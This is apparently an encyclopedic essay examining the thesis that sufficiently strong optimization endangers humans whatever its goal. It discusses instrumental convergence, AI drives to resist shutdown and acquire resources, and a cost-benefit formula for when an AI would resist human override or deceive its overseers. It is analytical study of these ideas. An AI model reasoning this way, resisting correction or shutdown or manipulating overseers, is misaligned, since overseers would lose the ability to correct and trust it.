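# The thesis that sufficiently strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target

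## What the thesis claims

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that the danger comes from a system's strength and hardly at all from its purpose. On this view, any process that pushes the world hard enough towards a fixed target endangers humans, whether the target is winning at chess, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. Either the outcomes that best meet the target exclude people, or the steps that lead to them harm people.

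The idea took shape around 2008. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote a series of blog posts about what he called optimization processes. One of them, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), discusses a proposal to build an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky replied that picking good answers out of all possible responses already takes powerful optimization, and that a process much more powerful than its makers is frightening if it "doesn't share your values", even when its only aim is to answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related argument about "a wide range" of final goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. All three authors attached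 a condition, but the blog post *Optimization & AI Risk* says more bluntly that "intelligence is optimization, and (too much) optimization is bad."

### Why "optimization process" and not "intelligence"

An optimization process is any process that reliably steers towards outcomes that some ordering ranks high. That ordering is the process's target. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns but knows where the car will end up, because the driver chooses the turns to get there. Similarly, someone watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can guess the winner but not the moves. Yudkowsky thought "intelligence" too narrow a word for such processes, because they include natural selection, which has no mind.

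Yudkowsky gave another reason in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). The word "goal" makes people imagine something with desires, and then wonder whether the AI would realise that its programmers had meant something else. To avoid this, he compared human intelligence with natural selection and an "outcome pump", a fictional physical effect that restricts which futures can occur without doing any thinking. All three narrow the future to a small part of what was possible, and nobody expects an outcome pump to reconsider. He had already written in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". In the wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, Davis, Grognor and greenrd likewise point to the human associations of the usual term.

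Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that works across many domains and is efficient, meaning it steers a lot with few resources. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the online supplement to his later book with Nate Soares, also defines intelligence by what it does, just as rocket engines and hamster wheels both count as engines though their insides have little in common.

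The category is very wide. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a room thermostat fits the description, since anyone can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. Agents are a narrower category, made up of systems that choose actions because of what they predict those actions will bring about. Kasparov is an agent, but natural selection and the thermostat are not. Since thermostats are not dangerous, the thesis depends heavily on the words "sufficiently strong".

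### Measuring strength in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a number for strength. The calculation needs the target's ordering and a measure on the state space, which is the set of all outcomes under consideration. One adds up the outcomes that rank at least as high as the outcome the process reached, divides by the total, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

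optimization power of x = −log₂ (measure of outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ measure of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which a process reaches the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes. Two of the eight rank at least that high, so the fraction of outcomes at least as good is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would count as 3 bits, and reaching the worst as 0. Each further bit halves the fraction, so a one-in-a-million result is 19.9 bits.

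The number of bits depends on what counts as a "random try", a question that *How to measure optimisation power* raises. In the example, if the two best outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, reaching the second best scores 1 bit instead of 2. Readers of Yudkowsky's posts also complained that the number ignores the resources used, so an exhaustive search gets the top score, and that it doesn't distinguish intelligence from wealth or political power. These limitations matter little for the thesis, because the outcome threatens people however it was reached. Optimization pressure is the term for effort, meaning how hard someone optimizes a given objective, for example by training a system longer or by picking the best of more samples.

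Bits measure how narrow a target is within a state space, but not how much that state space matters. Putting a shuffled deck of 52 cards into one prescribed order is harmless, yet it selects one arrangement out of about 8 × 10⁶⁷, or roughly 226 bits. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes a single bit. So the thesis has to be about steering the world that people live in. Even there, he admits, nobody can calculate the number of bits for most real problems. In practice, "sufficiently strong" is a comparison rather than a threshold in bits, and means something like "much stronger than the humans who might want to correct it".

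### Three readings of "whatever its target"

The phrase can mean every possible target, almost all targets under some measure, or every target that people could in practice specify.

The thesis is false if it covers every possible target. For example, a system could rank all worlds in which it has stopped running one second from now above all others, and draw no other distinction. It would halt and do nothing more. (A target of staying off forever would be a weaker counterexample, since the system might first act against the people who could restart it.) A defender may object that halting is not strong optimization, because if half of all outcomes share the top rank, reaching one of them takes only one bit of optimization. That objection doesn't apply to a target of keeping people well. Worlds in which billions of people live good lives are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so reaching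 them takes a great many bits, and every bit benefits people. Bostrom accepts that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) describes powerful optimization as something that could "harm or benefit humanity" on a global scale.

The "almost all" reading is closer to what the literature defends. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the claim he disputes as one about "a wide variety of agents". But "almost all" has no definite meaning without a way to weigh targets against each other. Suppose humans survive in one out of every million outcomes, and someone draws a strict ordering of the outcomes at random, with every ordering equally likely. By symmetry, the chance that the top outcome contains humans is one in a million. Under that measure the reading is nearly true, at least for a process that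 reaches the top of its ranking, but it is of little use to an engineer, because engineers do not choose targets at random. A similar worry applies to the means by which a process reaches its target. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

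On another reading, any target that engineers know how to write down, or to train into a system, becomes dangerous when optimized strongly enough. This reading has to be restricted to useful targets, because "halt at once" is easy to specify and harmless. The reasoning is that engineers install a proxy objective, an approximation of what they want, and strong optimization finds outcomes that satisfy the proxy but not what they want. *Optimization & AI Risk* gives the example of a genie's owner who asks it to keep him safe and ends up in a white room with soft walls. Yudkowsky's position in *Dreams of Friendliness* is close to this reading. He denies that "answer the questions the way we meant them" is simple to specify, without denying that someone could build a safe question-answering system. That is a judgement about the current state of a technique, so it could change as the technique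 improves.

Neither of these readings implies the other. Nearly every mathematically possible target could be dangerous while every target an engineer would choose is safe. Or dangerous targets could be rare, and engineers could still reliably end up with them.

### The argument in numbered premises

From here on, "the targets in question" means almost all targets or every useful target that people can specify, depending on the reading.

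1. A process steers the state of the world towards outcomes that its target ranks high, and does so more strongly than humans can correct.
2. Its outputs change things outside its task. **World access enters here.**
3. It can choose actions that nobody listed in advance, and some further action nearly always improves the outcome or the chance of reaching it. **Open-ended actions enter here.**

*The branch about ends*

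4. For the targets in question, the highest-ranking outcomes lack humans, or lack what humans need to live.
5. So a process that is strong enough to reach those outcomes removes humans, or removes what they live on.

*The branch about means*

6. For the targets in question, resources and freedom from interference help to reach high-ranking outcomes.
7. The process contains a representation of itself as an object that others can change, copy or switch off. **A self-model enters here.**
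8. So it takes actions that secure resources and prevent interference. People depend on the same resources and are able to interfere, and these actions harm them.

*Conclusion*

9. For the targets in question, a sufficiently strong optimization process harms humans, through its ends (5) or through its means (8).

Either branch alone is enough for the conclusion. The ends branch requires no planning, so even an outcome pump would satisfy it. The means branch, as it stands, is about agents, which pick actions for their predicted effects. Omohundro gave an example in the talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He said that a chess robot would resist being turned off, although the rules of chess include nothing about an off switch. He called such tendencies basic AI drives. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the wider pattern in which certain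 subgoals serve most final goals and many agents will therefore pursue them. He also notes that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

In premise 2, world access means the channels through which an optimizer's outputs affect things outside its task. Premise 3 concerns the action space, the set of outputs the optimizer can choose from. Bostrom gives an example in which premise 3 holds even though the target is modest. An agent whose target is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, because each check makes success slightly more probable. The example works only if the agent maximizes expected success and has no better use for the resources. Whether real systems behave like that is an empirical question.

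The "whatever its target" part of the thesis depends on premises 4 and 6, which can fail for particular targets or situations. Bostrom accepts that people might set things up so that an agent calculates the most digits of pi by serving human welfare. But he worries that the agent would stop cooperating if the situation changed and it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species.

### Two claims that resemble the thesis

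Readers often confuse the thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a philosopher who believes that fully rational beings would act morally can still accept the claim. He acknowledges some weak constraints, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

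Orthogonality is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It removes the reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become kind by itself. But it allows a benevolent superintelligence as readily as a paperclip maximizer, so it cannot show that strong optimization is dangerous, and it counts against the version of the thesis that covers every possible target. The thesis also doesn't strictly need orthogonality. If high intelligence were compatible with only a handful of goals, and all of them were dangerous when optimized strongly enough, the thesis would be true even though orthogonality was false.

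The thesis is also separate from the prediction that AI systems will have bad goals, which concerns what training and human malice will produce. The standard examples for the thesis use harmless goals, such as playing chess or computing digits of pi. The distinction affects the remedy, which is to specify better goals if the goals are at fault, and to build weaker optimizers or stop them early if the strength is. *Optimization & AI Risk* describes both accidents and misuse, including coups by people using AI, in terms of optimization strength, but says in a footnote that the problem might be wrong goal specification and concludes that it is "a bit of both".

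### Amount or kind

A rival view holds that danger depends on the kind of optimization, and that more of the same kind adds none. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, grants for the sake of argument that algorithms have goals but denies that they could be dangerous in the way Omohundro suggests. It argues that an algorithm for a specific problem has no use or meaning outside the search space that people defined for it. Extra computing power lets a chess program look further ahead, but it does not add "acquire another computer" to the legal moves. On this view, the card sorter with its 226 bits would be a typical optimizer.

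This is a good argument about programs whose designers fix the set of possible actions beforehand, but it has much less force against a system that produces arbitrary text or code. A commenter called Roko raised a different objection under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He distinguished an agent that sometimes acts to bring about certain futures from one that maximizes a fixed utility function (a numerical score for every state of the universe), and thought that only the first description applies to every intelligent agent. If he is right, a system could be very capable without pursuing its target to the extreme that the ends branch requires.

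Yudkowsky gives some weight to the kind of optimization as well as the amount. In a reply to Roko under *Optimization*, he named the ability to optimize across domains as part of what separates human intelligence from the narrow AI of that time. The disagreement is over whether, in practice, optimization can get stronger without becoming the dangerous kind. Perhaps only processes that model the world broadly, including themselves, can perform strongly on hard, open-ended tasks. In that case, anyone who builds a strong enough optimizer also builds the dangerous kind, and the thesis is right in substance. If engineers can instead keep making a system stronger while holding its action space and reach fixed, strength alone is harmless, and the danger comes from what premises 2, 3 and 7 add.

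## Why optimized outcomes might leave no room for humans

The ends branch of the thesis depends on premise 4, the claim that the outcomes a typical target ranks highest contain no humans or lack what humans need. The usual argument for this premise is a counting argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, food, temperatures in a narrow band and shelter from radiation, and losing any one of these can kill them. Very few arrangements of the matter on and around the Earth meet all these needs. A target that doesn't mention people ranks outcomes by something else, such as the number of paperclips, and so gives no reason to expect its highest-ranking outcomes to be among those few.

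*Optimization & AI Risk* argues informally that optimization squeezes the world into improbable states, so a world that someone else has strongly optimized is probably not one you would choose.

### A worked example

Suppose that survival takes forty conditions and that each of them holds in half of all outcomes, independently of the others. Humans are then present in 2⁻⁴⁰ of outcomes, or about one in 1.1 trillion. (Nobody has measured such a fraction, and forty is only a convenient number.) Suppose also that the target is independent of human presence, so that outcomes with people are exactly as common near the top of the ranking as anywhere else. A process with b bits of optimization power lands somewhere in the top 2⁻ᵇ of outcomes, and the chance that it lands on one with people is:

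chance that humans are present = 2^−(b + 40) ÷ 2^−b = 2^−40

A modest link between the target and people would still leave human survival very unlikely. Even if outcomes with people were a million times as likely as others to reach the top group, the chance of survival would be about one in a million.

The b cancels out, so in this model a random draw is just as likely to exclude people as a superintelligence's choice, which is a problem for a thesis about strength. Strength does affect whether a process could reach its target and also spare people. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, of which 2⁶⁰ contain people. After 30 bits of optimization, the top group has 2⁷⁰ outcomes, and about a billion of them contain people, so a designer could add the requirement "keep everyone alive" without compromising the original target. After 60 bits, the top group has about one such outcome. After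 70 bits, there is only a one in a thousand chance that it has any.

### Counting from a world that already contains people

The fraction of outcomes with living people depends on how one counts. If every arrangement of atoms in the solar system counts equally, the fraction is far smaller than 2⁻⁴⁰, because nearly all arrangements contain no organisms. If the target is independent of human presence, the calculation above then makes extinction nearly certain. One could instead count the futures that might follow from today, weighting each by its probability without the optimizer. People are present in most of these, at least for the next few decades. If that share is 99%, the same calculation gives a 99% chance of survival, however many bits the process has.

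Defenders can reply that we should not count the futures we would get by default, since a strong process reaches outcomes that would hardly ever happen by themselves. They can also deny that the target is independent of human presence in those futures. For example, making an astronomical number of paperclips would use up the available iron, land and energy, and people were using those resources. The second reply is better, but it replaces counting with a claim about physical competition, which needs its own support.

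The optimizer also starts from a world in which all forty conditions hold, and it may leave most of them alone. Suppose its activity upsets each condition independently with probability p, and nobody can restore a condition once it has failed. People then survive with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. That is 67% when p is 1% and about 1.5% when p is 10%. When p is one half, it is 2⁻⁴⁰, the same as for a world drawn at random. Defenders expect p to rise with the strength of the optimization, because a stronger process usually changes more of the world. The card sorter from the previous section is an exception, since its 226 bits of optimization change nothing outside the deck. Premise 4 therefore needs a reason why high scores require changing the conditions people depend on.

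### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

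For example, an optimizer might have 100 units of land to divide among paperclip factories, pin factories, farms and homes. Its objective gives 3 points for each unit used for paperclip factories and 2 for each unit used for pin factories, but doesn't include farms or homes. There are four variables (n = 4), and the objective depends on two of them (k = 2).

| Allocation | Paperclips | Pins | Farms | Homes | Score |
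|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Best score that spares farms and homes | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 150 |
| Three quarters of the maximum | 75 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 225 |
| Maximum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

A weak optimizer can raise the score from 125 to 150 without harming anyone. Above 150, every 3 points require removing one unit of farms or homes, and at 300 none are left. Even pins, which the objective includes, get no land, because the same land adds more to the score as a paperclip factory. The objective and the constraints are linear, so the best solution lies at a corner of the set of possible allocations, and with a single budget, each corner gives everything to one use.

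Unlike in the counting argument, the strength of the optimization matters in this example, and the starting world already has farms and homes in it. The argument assumes that factories can stand on farmland, which is the only reason the optimizer takes it. If no factory could be built there, the farms would not affect the score, and the optimizer would have no reason to touch them. Russell is therefore right to qualify his claim with "often." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and separately Marklund, have proved theorems giving exact conditions for results of this kind.

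### Targets that are bounded, local or indifferent

Many targets don't call for unlimited amounts of anything. Katja Grace, who leads surveys of AI researchers, points out in her blog post *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a utility function might be easy to satisfy, or might cover only the near future. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve her play. Similarly, a target might concern only the temperature of one building. Every outcome in which that building is warm then ranks equally high, and the easiest ones to reach from here still have people in them.

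Land can also be left over in the land example, if the objective counts no more than 60 units of factories of both kinds together. The maximum score is then 180, all from paperclip factories, and 40 units of land remain. The score is the same whether that land holds farms, homes or bare rock.

Defenders answer that indifference gives people no protection, since a process that ranks two outcomes equally may produce either. They add that even aims that look compatible can conflict. Grace herself gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably competing for it. And as Bostrom's example of the agent with 32 paperclips showed, an agent with a bounded target can still seek endlessly to become more certain that it has met the target.

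These replies have some force, but they are about means, and premise 4 was about ends. An agent that seizes energy to make sure of a modest result is dangerous because of how it pursues that result. For bounded and local targets, the ends branch mostly fails, and the thesis has to rely on the means branch. How much this weakens the thesis depends on which targets engineers choose. Grace thinks the demand for AI systems with very long-term goals may be limited, because people rarely plan a hundred years ahead. But her outline of the case she is criticizing includes an AI whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue, and such a system could be profitable for some time before it became disastrous.

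### Diminishing returns

Economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. This assumption rules out some extreme outcomes, but only among the goods that the objective includes. If the score is 3√x + 2√y, where x is the land for paperclip factories and y is the land for pin factories, the best split gives about 69% of the land to paperclips and 31% to pins. Farms and homes still get nothing, because one more unit of factory land always adds to the score.

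Giving people even a little weight in the objective can change the result, depending on the objective's form. Suppose land is divided between factories, with a weight of 99, and homes, with a weight of 1. A linear objective gives all the land to factories. The objective 99 ln(factories) + ln(homes) gives homes exactly 1% of the land, and the score would fall without limit as that share approached zero. If the budget were the Sun's energy output instead of land, 1% would be vastly more than humanity uses today.

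*On the fragility of values* considers the more general case of an AI that maximizes W + U, where U is what people value and W is something unrelated. If W can vary by at most one unit, the AI will never give up more than one unit of U for the sake of W. The outcome is therefore good as long as losing one unit of U matters little. The post concludes that values are "reasonably robust" once somebody has spelled them out in full, but fragile while they are being defined.

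Defenders of the thesis can accept all of this but reply that nobody knows how to write down U. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI would need a large amount of information in its utility function to do right without further human input, and that an AI built to pursue something simple would not behave acceptably. The second claim applies only to targets that somebody has to specify briefly and in advance, and it leaves open whether an AI could learn the missing information from people.

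### Targets that omit one thing people value

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* extends the argument to targets that are nearly right. He claims that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He supports this by considering what would happen if the goals left out just one component of human values, taking each component in turn.

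Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, which might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. He also imagines an optimizer that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

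Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is a product of evolution and that other minds need not have it, so a superintelligence might not see endless repetition as pointless. Most possible maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then spend the rest of their time on the best option they have found.

This conclusion differs from premise 4, because a future can be worthless by human standards even if nobody has died. Yudkowsky hedges it, saying that more than one omission would destroy all value, but explicitly not that every omission would. A reply to *On the fragility of values* argues that hundreds of the things we value are only means to other things, and that leaving one of these out of the final goals makes no difference. It suggests autonomy as a likely example. The same reply observes that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it.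 Human survival could likewise be a side effect of some other aim, for example if factories need workers. As with Bostrom's digits of pi, people would be safe only until something that used fewer resources could replace them.

Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component of value drops to zero, which reveals little about small errors. The same argument would imply that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, and Grace guesses that in 2009 people expected to build AI in a way closer to this. She also notes that people's values differ, so there must be some range of values that most of us would find tolerable, and whether an AI falls inside that range is a question of degree.

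Grace mentions one reply to her argument herself, that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its actual values could differ from them by any amount. Another reply is that generating a typical face is an easier test than the one that matters. An image generator produces pictures like those it has seen, while an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest by a learned standard, and the highest score may come from an error in that standard. The amount of optimization therefore still matters, because a small error that hardly matters in typical cases can decide the result of a thorough search.

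*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, a post on the same theme, takes this reasoning to its limit with a story about an engineer who has to fire a planet-destroying beam at Jupiter from an underground cavern. The engineer can predict the beam's direction with 97% confidence, and the remaining error destroys the Earth. Shielding, a quick off switch and a narrower beam all fail. The post concludes that a powerful optimizer will kill everyone unless its makers aim it exactly right from the start. It concedes that nothing in the story proves the analogy valid. The story also assumes the point in dispute by making the slightest contact with the tunnel wall fatal. In the land example, by contrast, a small weight on homes can be enough to preserve some of them.

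### How AI researchers judge the argument

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them read a summary of Russell's argument and then judged the problem it describes. Of these, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. Thirty-six percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it much harder. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

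A little over half agreed that Russell had identified a serious problem. That is much weaker than agreeing with premise 4, because a researcher could call the problem very important while thinking only of a recommendation system that maximizes clicks. Views seemed similarly mixed elsewhere in the survey. Most respondents (82.3%) thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, but "take actions to attain power" was the only one of the eleven listed traits that the median respondent rated as less likely than not.

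AI Impacts released its next survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of the respondents, 46% considered powerful AI with badly set goals a matter of substantial or extreme concern, which is the closest figure in the article to a verdict on Russell's argument. By comparison, 83% were that concerned about AI spreading false information. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

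Surveys like these measure how many researchers take a worry seriously. The results make it hard to dismiss this one as the preoccupation of a few bloggers, but they don't show whether the argument is sound. Only 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the later sample. Wording also has large effects. In 2024, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but didn't give the automation of every occupation the same chance until 2098. The respondents are experts on AI but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, not on forecasting.

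It is also unclear how many of them know the arguments in any detail. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how well they knew various terms. The abstract says only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Even so, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so many accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

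People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation is weak (−0.23) and could equally arise because people who already worry about AI read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four texts, including an excerpt from Russell's comment. Readers rated Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount.

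## The argument from basic AI drives

The means branch of the thesis starts from the ordinary observation that most projects go better for someone who stays alive, has plenty of resources and isn't interrupted. In 2008 Omohundro applied this to machines, using a chess-playing robot as his example because it seemed so harmless. In the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that the robot will copy itself onto other people's computers, steal resources and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

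Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. This definition excludes the ordinary chess programs that the Responsible Intelligent Systems project had in mind. Omohundro's robot can choose any action it is physically able to carry out and can predict effects beyond the board, so the argument assumes from the start that the system can act in the world and that its choice of actions is open-ended.

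### Five drives and their premises

Omohundro's argument for a drive towards self-improvement starts from the premise that a better algorithm helps in every later game. If the robot can edit its own software, a single improvement may help it more than any number of good moves. Omohundro doubts that engineers could prevent this. A capable system would try to get around a lock on its code, and if its makers gave it an aversion to editing itself, it might build a separate program to do the improved computation. But self-improvement is risky for the system, since a faulty edit could change its goals, so Omohundro expects it to study itself carefully before making changes. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) cites a less confident view from Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control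 the goals of its improved successor.

Omohundro derives the drive toward rationality from the premise that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling between the cities, burning fuel without ending up better off. He also appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Competitors push people and animals to correct only the inconsistencies that somebody currently exploits, but a self-improving system could look for all of its own. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet an exploiter loses little by remaining somewhat incoherent. The drive toward rationality is not threatening by itself, but the other drives are much less predictable in a system that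 doesn't pursue one goal consistently.

If a system judges proposed changes by its current goals, it will also protect its utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on Omohundro's website, gives the example of someone who tries to make the chess robot play checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would mean less chess, which is worse by its current goals. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might reward its own alteration, or it might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. An agent might also openly adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

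To have a reason to protect itself, a system needs only a goal that requires it to be running. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to the point that a robot that is switched off can't play chess. The robot doesn't have to fear death, but it must be able to represent its own shutdown. The argument also assumes that nothing else will pursue the goal in the robot's place. If an identical robot would take over the game, the first would have little reason to avoid being switched off.

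Finally, Omohundro says that systems will acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps with almost every goal. He also assumes that the system has no prior concern for the people it hurts in getting them. The harm comes from that omission, much as the farms disappeared in the land example because the objective didn't include them.

### Bostrom's version

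Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word suggested an inner urge. He pointed out that most people fill out tax returns without having a drive to do so, because not filing would disrupt many of their other plans. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he claims that some subgoals are useful for many final goals and in "a wide range of situations". He lists five and qualifies each one.

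| Bostrom's subgoal | Nearest drive in Omohundro | When the reason for it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | The agent can copy itself, so no single copy matters much |
| Goal-content integrity | Preserving the utility function | Changing its goals would win the agent trust or save storage |
| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement, rationality | The agent can rely on expert advice |
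| Technological perfection | Self-improvement | Developing and learning the technology costs more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Acquiring resources | The agent can't use the resources cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

The reasons to acquire resources are strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. Bostrom argues that even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use matter from other star systems to compute better plans and build stronger defences. Once it had self-replicating probes, collecting that matter would take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it. In his account, a modest goal leads to unlimited acquisition only when technology is advanced enough to make acquisition that easy.

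### How useful subgoals become dangerous

The drives to acquire resources and to protect oneself do not by themselves imply harm to anyone. A robot can act on them by buying electricity and keeping a backup. Bales and colleagues, like Bostrom, trace the danger to people's ability to interfere and to the resources people rely on.

The possibility of interference gives a system a reason to act against people only if it expects them to intervene and expects to lose something when they do. Owners have little reason to interfere with a robot that quietly plays chess in a club. If it starts stealing electricity, they have a reason to unplug it, and it then has more to gain from stopping them. Conflict over resources and conflict over interference can therefore reinforce each other.

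An AI system would compete with people for resources only if taking them were easier than buying them or finding them elsewhere. For a weak system it usually isn't, because people defend what they own. A system much stronger than its owners could take what it needed without paying, so the amount of optimization matters. But the argument still has to show that taking resources would serve a particular goal better than the alternatives, not just that the system could take them.

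### Human override as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to isolate the part of the argument that depends least on the goal. Suppose people can stop or redirect a system at any time. If they do so with probability v, and the system then loses L units of whatever it pursues, its expected loss is v × L. Whether the units are chess games or digits of pi, the system can expect to get more of them if people become less likely to intervene.

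Clark concedes that this claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met. The goal has to take time and require the system to keep running with its objective unchanged. The system also has to regard its goal as "settled", which for Clark means that it expects to learn nothing about its objective from a human override and doesn't expect people to catch its mistakes. A system could be certain of its goal and still welcome oversight because it knows that it makes errors. If it is uncertain about its goal, it may do best to defer to people, given some assumptions about how reliable their judgement is.

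Settledness is a hard condition to meet for a system that often makes mistakes and has accurate beliefs about them. It becomes easier to meet as the system becomes more competent than its overseers, because they catch fewer of its errors. This is another way strength could produce danger, although Clark acknowledges that nobody has established how common settled systems are.

The basic claim covers only goals that don't themselves require people to exist and do well. Clark's most original argument is about the remaining goals. A system that really aims at human welfare has no reason to exterminate humans, but it may still have a reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. Suppose ten overseers are responsible for a system that serves a million people, and the system adds up everyone's welfare. Even if deceiving the overseers wiped out all their welfare, the total would fall by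 only about one part in 100,000. The loss would be much larger if the objective counted living under an unaccountable system as a harm to everyone, and the argument fails if the objective forbids manipulation outright.

Clark gives a reason to think that people could lose control of a system even if its target is keeping them well. This matters for the thesis because that target looked like a clear counterexample to the claim that every target is dangerous. Losing control is a much weaker result than extinction, though, and it follows only if the system gains more than it loses by manipulating its overseers.

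### Whether resistance is worth its price

Clark is careful to say that the argument "establishes a sign, not a policy". A system could respond to the possibility of an override by complying, by making itself indispensable, by influencing its overseers or by removing them. Compared with complying, the expected gain from any other response is:

gain = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the response succeeds, and Δ is how much of the lost value it recovers if it does. The attempt itself reduces value by c. With probability p, it also provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, which causes a loss of d′.

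Suppose a system would score 100 points if nobody interfered. There is a 5% chance that people will override it, which would lower its score by 80 points, so its expected loss d is 4 and complying yields an expected 96. The system loses 1 point by trying to disable the override. If the attempt succeeds, it avoids the expected loss of 4 points, but if the attempt fails, people shut it down and it scores nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 97% of the time. If the chance of an override were 50%, d would be 40 and the threshold would fall to 61%. But people also supply electricity and spare parts. If losing those supplies would lower the system's score by 4 points or more, removing people wouldn't be worthwhile in the 5% case even if success were certain.

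Grace makes a similar point without the algebra. She would like some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would probably help if it took no effort. But it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea "doesn't bear considering" for almost any human goal. She agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an advanced AI than for her. The question is whether it would be so much easier that a plan which is absurd for a person becomes the AI's best option. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy too much from Amazon, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

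Defenders can correctly answer that greater strength raises q and lowers c, so the calculation shifts towards resistance as systems improve. But a system that already expects to achieve nearly everything it aims at gains almost nothing by removing people. If that gain is smaller than c, no probability of success makes the attempt worthwhile. How strong is "sufficiently strong" therefore depends on the target, and for some targets no level of strength may be enough unless c falls almost to zero.

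### Thorstad's three claims

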